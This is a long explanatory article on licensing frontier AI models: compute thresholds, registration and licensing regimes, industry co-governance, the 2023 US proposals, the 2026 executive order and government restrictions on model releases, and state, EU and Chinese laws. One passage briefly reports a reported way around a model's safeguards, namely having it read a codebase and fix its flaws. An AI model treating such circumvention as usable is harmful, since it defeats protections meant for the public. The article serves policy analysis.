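# Licensing Frontier AI Models and Sharing Their Regulation with Industry

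## The main terms and how the debate began

Frontier AI licensing is a proposed form of regulation that would require a company to get permission before training, using or releasing one of the most capable AI models. Governments already license banks, airlines, drugs and nuclear plants. Since 2023, a number of legislators, researchers and heads of AI companies have argued that the most powerful AI systems should be licensed too. Because the companies that build these systems know far more about them than any government office does, several plans would also give the companies a formal role in writing or enforcing the rules. Critics reply that the companies would use that role to favor themselves. Most of the debate takes place in the United States, where the companies with the strongest models are based.

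### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) added that the model could have capabilities that pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose "could" because most of the precautions they wanted apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They left out narrow systems, such as a program that only designs toxic molecules, and admitted that their definition was too loose for a statute. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models" for much the same thing, and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that these terms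 overlap but are not synonyms.

A law on frontier AI needs a threshold that companies can check themselves against, and most such laws set it in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Each operation is called a FLOP. One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

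This number is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test and no users to count. It is easy to calculate, and the cloud company that supplied the chips can confirm it without learning any trade secrets. It also roughly tracks capability, because researchers have found regular relationships ("scaling laws") between training compute and how well the resulting model predicts its data. Since compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts small firms.

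Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and they want it only as a first filter. The threshold would select models for testing, and the tests would determine which safeguards the developer needs. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute required for a given level of ability, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse guide to what a model can do. Their 2024 advice to count only the main training run, since later tuning usually added about 1% to the total, has also become dated. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), reinforcement learning, a further stage of training, and the compute a model uses while it answers had both grown in importance by 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold regime that attaches a duty to the compute used in answering. It also lists four ways, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a model with frontier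 abilities while staying under a training threshold: tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model already trained, or spend more compute at the time of use.

The number of models a rule covers depends heavily on its compute threshold. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and also require the developer to have had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10^26 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The European compute threshold therefore covers about six times as many models as the American one.

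Two invented models show how this works. Model A took 3×10^26 FLOP to train, or about 1.6 million A100 chips running for a week. Its developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and keeps the weights (the trained parameters) closed, so customers can use it only through the company's own service. Model A scores above the level the testers consider dangerous on a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Model B took 5×10^25 FLOP, a sixth as much, and is open-weight, so anyone can download it and nobody can recall it afterwards.

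Model A exceeds the thresholds in California, New York and the European Union, while Model B exceeds only the European Union's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes moving thresholds, which would cover any new model within a set factor of the largest one trained so far. If Model A were the largest, a factor of ten would include Model B, but a factor of about three would not. None of these thresholds depends on the biology test, so Model A would exceed the same ones even with a harmless score, and Model B could be dangerous without anyone having checked.

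### From registration to a permit for training

Once a model crosses the threshold for regulation, the law has to impose some duty, which can range from very light to very strict.

| Rule | What the developer must do | What it means for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Give the government basic facts about itself or the model | The developer files the facts and releases the model |
| Duty to report | Keep the government informed of test results, security measures and accidents | The government learns of the biology score, and the release goes ahead |
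| Mandatory test | Put the model through set tests before release | The developer cannot skip the biology test, but a bad score has only the consequences that the law spells out |
| Licence for a model | Get permission to release this particular model | The regulator can refuse until the developer fixes the problem |
| Licence for a developer | Hold permission to be in the business at all | The regulator can withdraw the licence and stop the company's other models too |
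| Permit for a training run | Get permission before training begins | The regulator could have refused before Model A existed |

The biggest step in the table is from a mandatory test to a licence. A licence is permission that a developer must obtain in advance and that the regulator can refuse or withdraw. Releasing a model without this permission is unlawful, whereas the lighter rules allow any release that no other law forbids.

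Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, company or product "be known to a government agency" in order to take part legally in a market. Pure registration gives the government no power to refuse, though the line between registration and licensing is easy to blur. Hadfield would also penalize commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered, and would give the government an "off-switch", the power to suspend a registration when it discovers a serious enough risk. A registry with this power is close to a licensing system because the government can stop a developer, even though the developer does not need permission to start.

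The table's ranking of the two kinds of licence is also less firm than it appears. Losing a developer's licence hurts a company more than losing permission for one product. But a regulator that licenses companies does not have to examine every model they make, and the companies may well find that less burdensome. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

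The case for requiring permits to train starts from what can go wrong before release. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use new models internally first. They compare this to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for test flights in the United States. The regulator would have no test scores at that stage, so it would have to base a permit on things like the developer's security and its assessment of the risks ahead. The strictest versions come from proposals for international agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these, four of which include thresholds. Two would license or monitor training above 10^25 FLOP and ban it above 10^27, so Model A and Model B would both have been licensed or monitored but not banned. The other two set their bans at 10^25 and 10^24, and would have forbidden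 both models.

### Who makes the rules

The simplest arrangement is for each company to write and enforce its own rules, by publishing a safety policy and promising to follow it. Companies can also act together through an industry association. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are large developers, has issued guidance on how to measure training compute. Both approaches are voluntary self-regulation, meaning that no public authority enforces the rules and a company that breaks them mainly risks damage to its reputation.

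Despite its name, a self-regulatory organization (SRO) works under a government agency. It is a private body, run partly by the industry, that writes and enforces binding rules. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that an SRO's rules bind its members with the force of law. A member that objects can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The model furthest from self-regulation is a public agency that writes and enforces the rules itself, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does for aircraft.

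Co-governance is any arrangement in which government and industry share the power to make or enforce rules. The SRO is its main form. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes another, in which government authorizes private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Later proposals call these private bodies independent verification organizations.

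Who makes the rules is a separate choice from how strict they are. A self-regulatory organization could run a full licensing system, and a public agency might do no more than keep a register. People who say they want "an FAA for AI" or "a FINRA for AI" are making both choices at once, and a reader can agree with one choice but not the other.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing entered mainstream American politics on 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman agreed. When later asked for specific reforms, he first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain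 scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also proposed independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment.

Altman proposed licensing much more powerful future systems, not the products then on sale. He said that compute would be the easiest measure for setting the threshold, but that he would prefer one based on capabilities, such as the ability to help create new biological agents. Model A would need a licence on either measure, while Model B might need one, depending on its test results.

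Witnesses at the same hearing raised the main objections. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, and did not think a new one was necessary. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus liked the idea of a safety review modelled on drug approval, but warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The burden might grow so heavy, he said, "that only the big players can do it". Altman himself warned about the burden on small companies.

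Two papers followed in July. In *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023) noted that governments knew only what the companies chose to tell them. They proposed a national registry for models at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would disclose, in confidence, each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, and a developer that filed deceptive information could lose its registration. The proposal required no tests and set no safety standards. They described it as a foundation for a licensing system that legislators could build later if they saw the need.

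The other paper was *Frontier AI Regulation*, from which the definition of a frontier model above comes. Anderljung and colleagues set out three building blocks. The first is a process for writing safety standards and keeping them current. The second is visibility, which means registration, reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so that regulators know what is going on. The third is a way to make companies comply, and here the options run from voluntary certification, through a regulator with the power to fine, to licences. The paper judged self-regulation unlikely to be enough. It was cautious about licences too, which it would reserve for the riskiest activities and thought potentially excessive for the models of 2023. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in a summary under the same title, called suspicion of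 their involvement healthy. (Hadfield, an adviser to OpenAI, was an author of both July papers.)

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, went further in September. Their one-page plan, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have to run programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. The plan gave GPT-4 as its example of a sophisticated model, so it would have covered a product already in use. Altman and the two July papers had avoided covering existing products.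 Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of the year (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*), but Congress never enacted the framework. A later bill from the same two senators, described in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, centres on requiring developers to submit advanced systems for testing before deployment, with penalties for those that do not.

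### Why the question returned in 2026

For a while the debate over licensing seemed to be over. The Trump administration set out to remove AI regulation and fought the states that tried to add some. Then in April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that, according to CSIS, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Over the summer the federal government twice stepped in to restrict or delay frontier models, and by August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration regularly prevented releases "based on unspecified criteria". The United States now had informal licensing, in which a government has no licensing statute but controls releases through pressure or powers meant for other purposes. This somewhat changed the debate, which in 2023 had been about whether the government should ever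 be able to stop a release.

The companies had also changed their position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in July that, within about five weeks, the heads of three rival developers had published plans for outside testing of frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the FAA, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body like FINRA, and Altman wanted an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

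There are now four main positions in the American debate. Some people favour licensing by a public agency with the power to block a release. Others would give the job to an industry body under government supervision. A third group would rely on the companies' voluntary commitments, checked by private auditors. A fourth opposes release licences altogether, partly for the reason Marcus gave in 2023, that only the largest companies can afford the paperwork.

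## Registration and release controls already in force

No U.S. federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. But in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, and two weeks later it helped decide which customers could use OpenAI's. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that rely mostly on disclosure. China approves public AI services before they launch.

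### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. Its third section, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking agency, makes that decision. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days, and agree with officials on the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

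The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though press accounts usually describe them as 30 days before launch. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm memo by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, also places this narrow release after the government's access period and before release to the general public. The order sets no limit on how long the narrow release can last.

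Model A might fall outside this scheme. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a worrying biology score does not affect whether the NSA designates a model. Model A's developer also cannot look up the threshold, as it could with 10^26 FLOP, because the government keeps it classified and shares its assessments "as appropriate".

According to Lawfare, the order moved the work into the security establishment and away from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office that had run the government's evaluations until then. Lawfare also reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. One worry about the draft was that a voluntary review could become licensing.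 The signed order addresses this with a provision that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The disclaimer covers only that section of the order, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose model spent 60 days under review could not sue over the 30-day limit. Levi and colleagues noted that a company faces no penalty for not taking part, but thought it might be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts.

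### The interventions of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

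Formally, this was an export licence requirement. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export".

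The essay doubts that using a chatbot counts as a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, such as source code, and a person who types a question to Fable never sees its code or weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department's best reply is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules on deemed exports exempt compiled software, even though engineers can work back from it to the source code with enough effort, and the essay sees no good reason to treat distillation differently. It also notes that the letter restricted all foreigners but cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a set of countries including Russia and China. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government dropped the restriction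 a week later, before any court had settled the question.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could also find. This is the account of a company with a lot to lose. But if Anthropic did spend the weeks before launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others, as it says, then cooperating before release did not protect it afterwards. It supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

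Officials first restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). General access to Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a post quoted by GovCon Wire that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", which is the kind of approval a licensing office gives.

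With OpenAI, the government acted before the release and without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened a limited preview the next day. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration would approve customers case by case, and it was unclear what made a customer eligible.

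In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default" but called it the strongest path to a wide release within weeks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) cited an Axios report that the White House had cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. The wider launch was set for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

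### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest argument that these controls amount to licensing. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the administration set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it. He sees the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and believes OpenAI took note. The evidence that OpenAI was responding to that threat is mostly timing, since it accepted limits exactly two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI's own explanation, that going along was the best way to a full launch, is consistent with Conner's argument but doesn't prove it.

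The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most regulation, also calls the arrangement licensing in disguise. It considers informal control "somehow worse than a formal licensing process" because outsiders cannot trace the decisions and companies cannot dispute them. It also says companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for this because Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing.

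The two interventions also differed in law. For 18 days, export law barred Anthropic from serving foreign users without a licence. OpenAI received only a request, and could have launched in June if it was willing to risk the government's response. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the government as having used the new voluntary system to shape both releases, but the agencies were still designing that system in June. Informal licensing is a fair name for the combination, because a company that wanted to release a model at the same level that summer would have been reckless not to ask the government first.

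### The secret framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework on time, at the start of August. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), it was supposed to cover the confidentiality, security and intellectual-property rules for the government's access, and the trusted partners. Officials chose not to publish the framework, although the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework itself.

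Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the arrangement in late July and sent in edits, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The companies at a White House meeting in August then agreed to the arrangement, Fortune (2026) reported in a later article, while the thresholds and the list of partners remained unknown to the public and much of the industry. A small developer may therefore have to plan a release around rules that its largest competitors helped edit.

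The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Allen (2026), writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained that it had requested the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group.

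The government had to supply an index of the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index, which lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July. The record the government cites for its legal authority is a draft of the executive order from May. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. More than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale, the government was therefore still telling developers which partners it had cleared.

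The process, as far as the public can see, lacks three ordinary features of a licensing law: criteria, a full set of deadlines and a route of appeal. Tech Policy Press wrote that it had run for two months with no published criteria, no defined timelines and no legal basis beyond government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would hurt them more than complying. The order sets a 30-day limit for government access but none for the trusted-partner stage. A company can challenge a written refusal in court, but OpenAI received only a request. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, and wants Congress to make that power subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

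In a second article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who can read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has agreements with developers to test frontier models before release. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

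Open-weight models are another gap. Allen describes the framework as covering models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If that is right, it leaves out Model B. Of the two models, this is the one that nobody can recall after release, so only a check before release can work.

Other federal efforts have followed or run alongside the framework, including a September 2026 accord between the White House and the companies, a stalled order that would set up an SRO, and several bills in Congress. A Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has a 120-day deadline.

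### State and European laws

The written laws are easier to classify, because anyone can read what they allow a government to do.

| Law | Kind of control | What it means for Model A |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Neither a licence nor a registration | The developer publishes its safety rules and a report on the model, then releases it |
| New York, RAISE Act | Registration of the developer | The developer registers, publishes its safety rules and releases the model |
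| Illinois, SB 315 | Neither a licence nor a registration | The release goes ahead, and from 2028 an auditor checks the developer every year |
| European Union, AI Act | Registration of the model, with a power to restrict it | The developer notifies the European Commission and need not wait for approval |
| China, generative AI measures | In effect a licence for a public service | The developer cannot open the service to the public until the regulator accepts it |

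California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers. Under SB 53, Model A's developer could disclose the bad biology result, explain why it thought its safeguards were good enough, and release the model the same day. Its main legal risk would be breaking its own framework, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of its $2 billion annual revenue.

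New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but adds registration and shortens the time for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has already opened the register. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without that ban. The ban would not have been a licence, since it did not require official approval in advance. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024 in SB 1047, which also required developers to have a way to shut a model down before they began training it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

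Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit examines how a company works, and a developer that releases a model every few months could release several between audits.

Unlike the three state laws, the European Union's AI Act covers Model B as well as Model A. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. The developer of any model classified as posing systemic risk must test it, reduce those risks, protect it from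 theft and report serious incidents, even if the model is open-weight.

A developer does not need the Commission's consent to release a model, so the notification is a registration. But the Commission can later order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are close to the registry with an "off-switch" that Hadfield proposed. A recall would work on Model A, which runs on its developer's own servers. For Model B, it would stop new official downloads but not affect copies people already have.

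The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally before release. The AI Office reads the report but does not issue an approval, so the company can release the model without one.

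### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. They do not apply to models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public in mainland China.

The developer first assesses its own system against a national standard. The 2024 standard called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The developer then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews the documents and tests the model before passing the case to the national office. A service that succeeds gets a filing number and a place on a public list. An app built on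 a model that has already completed this process needs only a simpler registration with the province.

The Chinese term, *bei'an*, means a filing for the record. The process is formally a registration, but it works as a licence because the regulator can reject an application, and a service without a number cannot legally open to the public. Unlike most American proposals, it mainly targets risks from content, including threats to the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Model A could therefore plausibly pass despite its biology score and fail over its answers about politics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, uses China as a warning for this reason. An official who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions on what its model may say, and the institute fears that White House reviews could lead to similar demands.

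By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them in that year, so the system has not stopped Chinese companies from launching many products. There is less evidence on delay, because the official lists include only the services that passed, without how long they waited or how many others failed. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public five and a half months later, on 31 August, though the government was still writing the rules for most of that time. A person at an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed on the first attempt for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

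## Licensing by a public agency

Supporters of public licensing want a statute that sets out who can stop a frontier model, on what grounds, how quickly and with what right of appeal. Their plans range from letting an agency block the occasional dangerous release to halting all advanced development until a new federal department exists to approve it.

### Why a public gatekeeper

Governments let companies sell many products without prior approval and hold them liable if someone gets hurt. A toaster company that expects to pay for burnt kitchens has a reason to build safe toasters. Liability works badly for the worst harms a frontier model could contribute to, because nobody can recall an engineered virus and no developer could pay for the damage. Damages of $200 billion would equal a hundred years of revenue for Model A's developer. Since a company can't lose more than everything it owns,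 the threat of lawsuits gives it no more reason to prevent a disaster of that size than to prevent one just big enough to bankrupt it. A check before release doesn't depend on that threat.

Competition also puts a developer at a disadvantage if it delays a release to make its model safer. Suppose Model A's developer sees the biology result and spends three months improving its safeguards. Customers may move to a rival in the meantime, and if the rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the delay will not have made the public safer. Every developer can reason this way, including those willing to wait if the others did. Requiring all of them to have a licence would remove the disadvantage of waiting.

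Sen. Bernie Sanders' office argues that this has already happened. It cites past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and says none of them took meaningful steps to back up those promises. But the promises were conditional, so continuing development does not by itself break them. The companies themselves judged whether the conditions had been met, which is a better argument for an outside gatekeeper than the accusation of bad faith.

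Only a government can require an unwilling developer to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups made this point in a September letter to Senate leaders. They welcomed companies' recent voluntary transparency commitments, but wrote that these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits.

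A government can bind only the developers within its reach. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who wants to pause advanced AI development, acknowledged that some people in the industry and elsewhere oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is stronger against controls on training than against controls on release, because a foreign company that wants to sell to Americans would need the same release licence as an American one, but a US training permit would not slow its research.

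Amodei, who supports regulation, makes one of the better arguments for caution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects can be hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic has had this trouble with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei warns that a fixed list of requirements can miss some of the biggest risks while 95% of the compliance effort goes to requirements that matter very little. Congress cannot rewrite a statute as easily as a company can rewrite its own policy, so until recently Amodei favoured transparency laws. He changed his mind after Mythos, which he thinks showed that the risks are now real enough to write binding rules for.

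### How a licence would work

A full licensing procedure has eight steps, in roughly the order that drug and aircraft regulators follow. The first is a trigger, such as a compute threshold, so that Model A's developer would know before training began that it needed a licence.

Next, the developer prepares a safety file describing what the model can do, how the company tested it, what safeguards it has, how the company protects the weights from theft and what risk remains. An independent tester then examines the model. For Model A, the tester must find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon if it had no safeguards, and whether a customer could get that help through the company's service. The answer could be yes to the first question and no to the second, so the licensing decision can depend heavily on which question the law uses as its test.

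The agency then decides whether to allow the model. Tests of AI models often leave room for doubt, so the law has to specify who carries the burden of proof. When the evidence is inconclusive, Model A stays off the market if the developer must show that it is safe enough, but can be released if the agency must show that it is dangerous. The law also has to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The developer must keep waiting if it needs a licence, but can go ahead if the agency only has the power to block a release.

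An approval can come with conditions. The agency might allow Model A only for biologists whose identity the company has verified, or require the company to keep a particular filter running. Monitoring continues after release because users find new ways around safeguards and developers keep updating their models. The law must therefore specify how large an update needs a new approval. If something goes wrong, the agency can withdraw the licence, though for an open-weight model like Model B, withdrawal may come too late.

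The last step is an appeal, usually to a court. Speed matters more than in most industries, because a model will be obsolete by the time a developer wins a two-year appeal. But a dangerous model that stays on sale during the appeal could cause harm before the court rules.

### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

In the same essay, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people when badly made. He wants regulation modelled on the FAA. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested by a qualified third party, which could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks, with protections against political favouritism. He adds that the most powerful systems may, perhaps fairly soon, resemble nuclear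 materials more than aircraft, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

Anthropic (2026) published the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, alongside the essay. The rules would apply to developers whose models require more than 10^25 FLOP and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the European Union's. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory that has hardly any customers yet.

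The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. A developer would have to test for all four, publish the results in a report on each significant new model, and publish a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would have to tell the agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, it would have to begin engaging an outside evaluator on a regular basis. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports and the developer's most capable models, and would publish its own view of whether the developer had judged the risks correctly.

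Anthropic sees an obvious weakness in letting developers choose their evaluators, since they could pick the least demanding ones. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, especially in high-stakes cases, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators. It would like a government agency to be able to do the whole job eventually.

On the power to block, the framework is more tentative than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. It offers a set of options that lawmakers can combine, and says they could begin with a lighter version. In the main one, an agency could act in four situations:

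- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. One optional limit would require the agency to go to court for any of these remedies, with emergency measures for imminent dangers. Another would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

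That second limit makes the evaluator the most important person in the system. If a qualified evaluator with full access decided that Model A was safe, and the agency's own scientists disagreed, the agency could do nothing. The framework also doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a model goes on sale. The developer must engage one "regularly" and publish the model's report when it deploys the model, so it could release a dangerous model before the evaluator has reviewed it. The agency's power to block a model is therefore not strictly a licensing power. Congress could easily require developers to wait for the evaluation, and the comparison with the FAA fits well only if it does.

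Under these limits, an agency could not send a developer an unexplained letter like the one that led Anthropic to shut off Fable in June. But that letter relied on export controls, which the framework does not change, so Congress would have to address those separately to prevent another such letter.

### The bills in Congress

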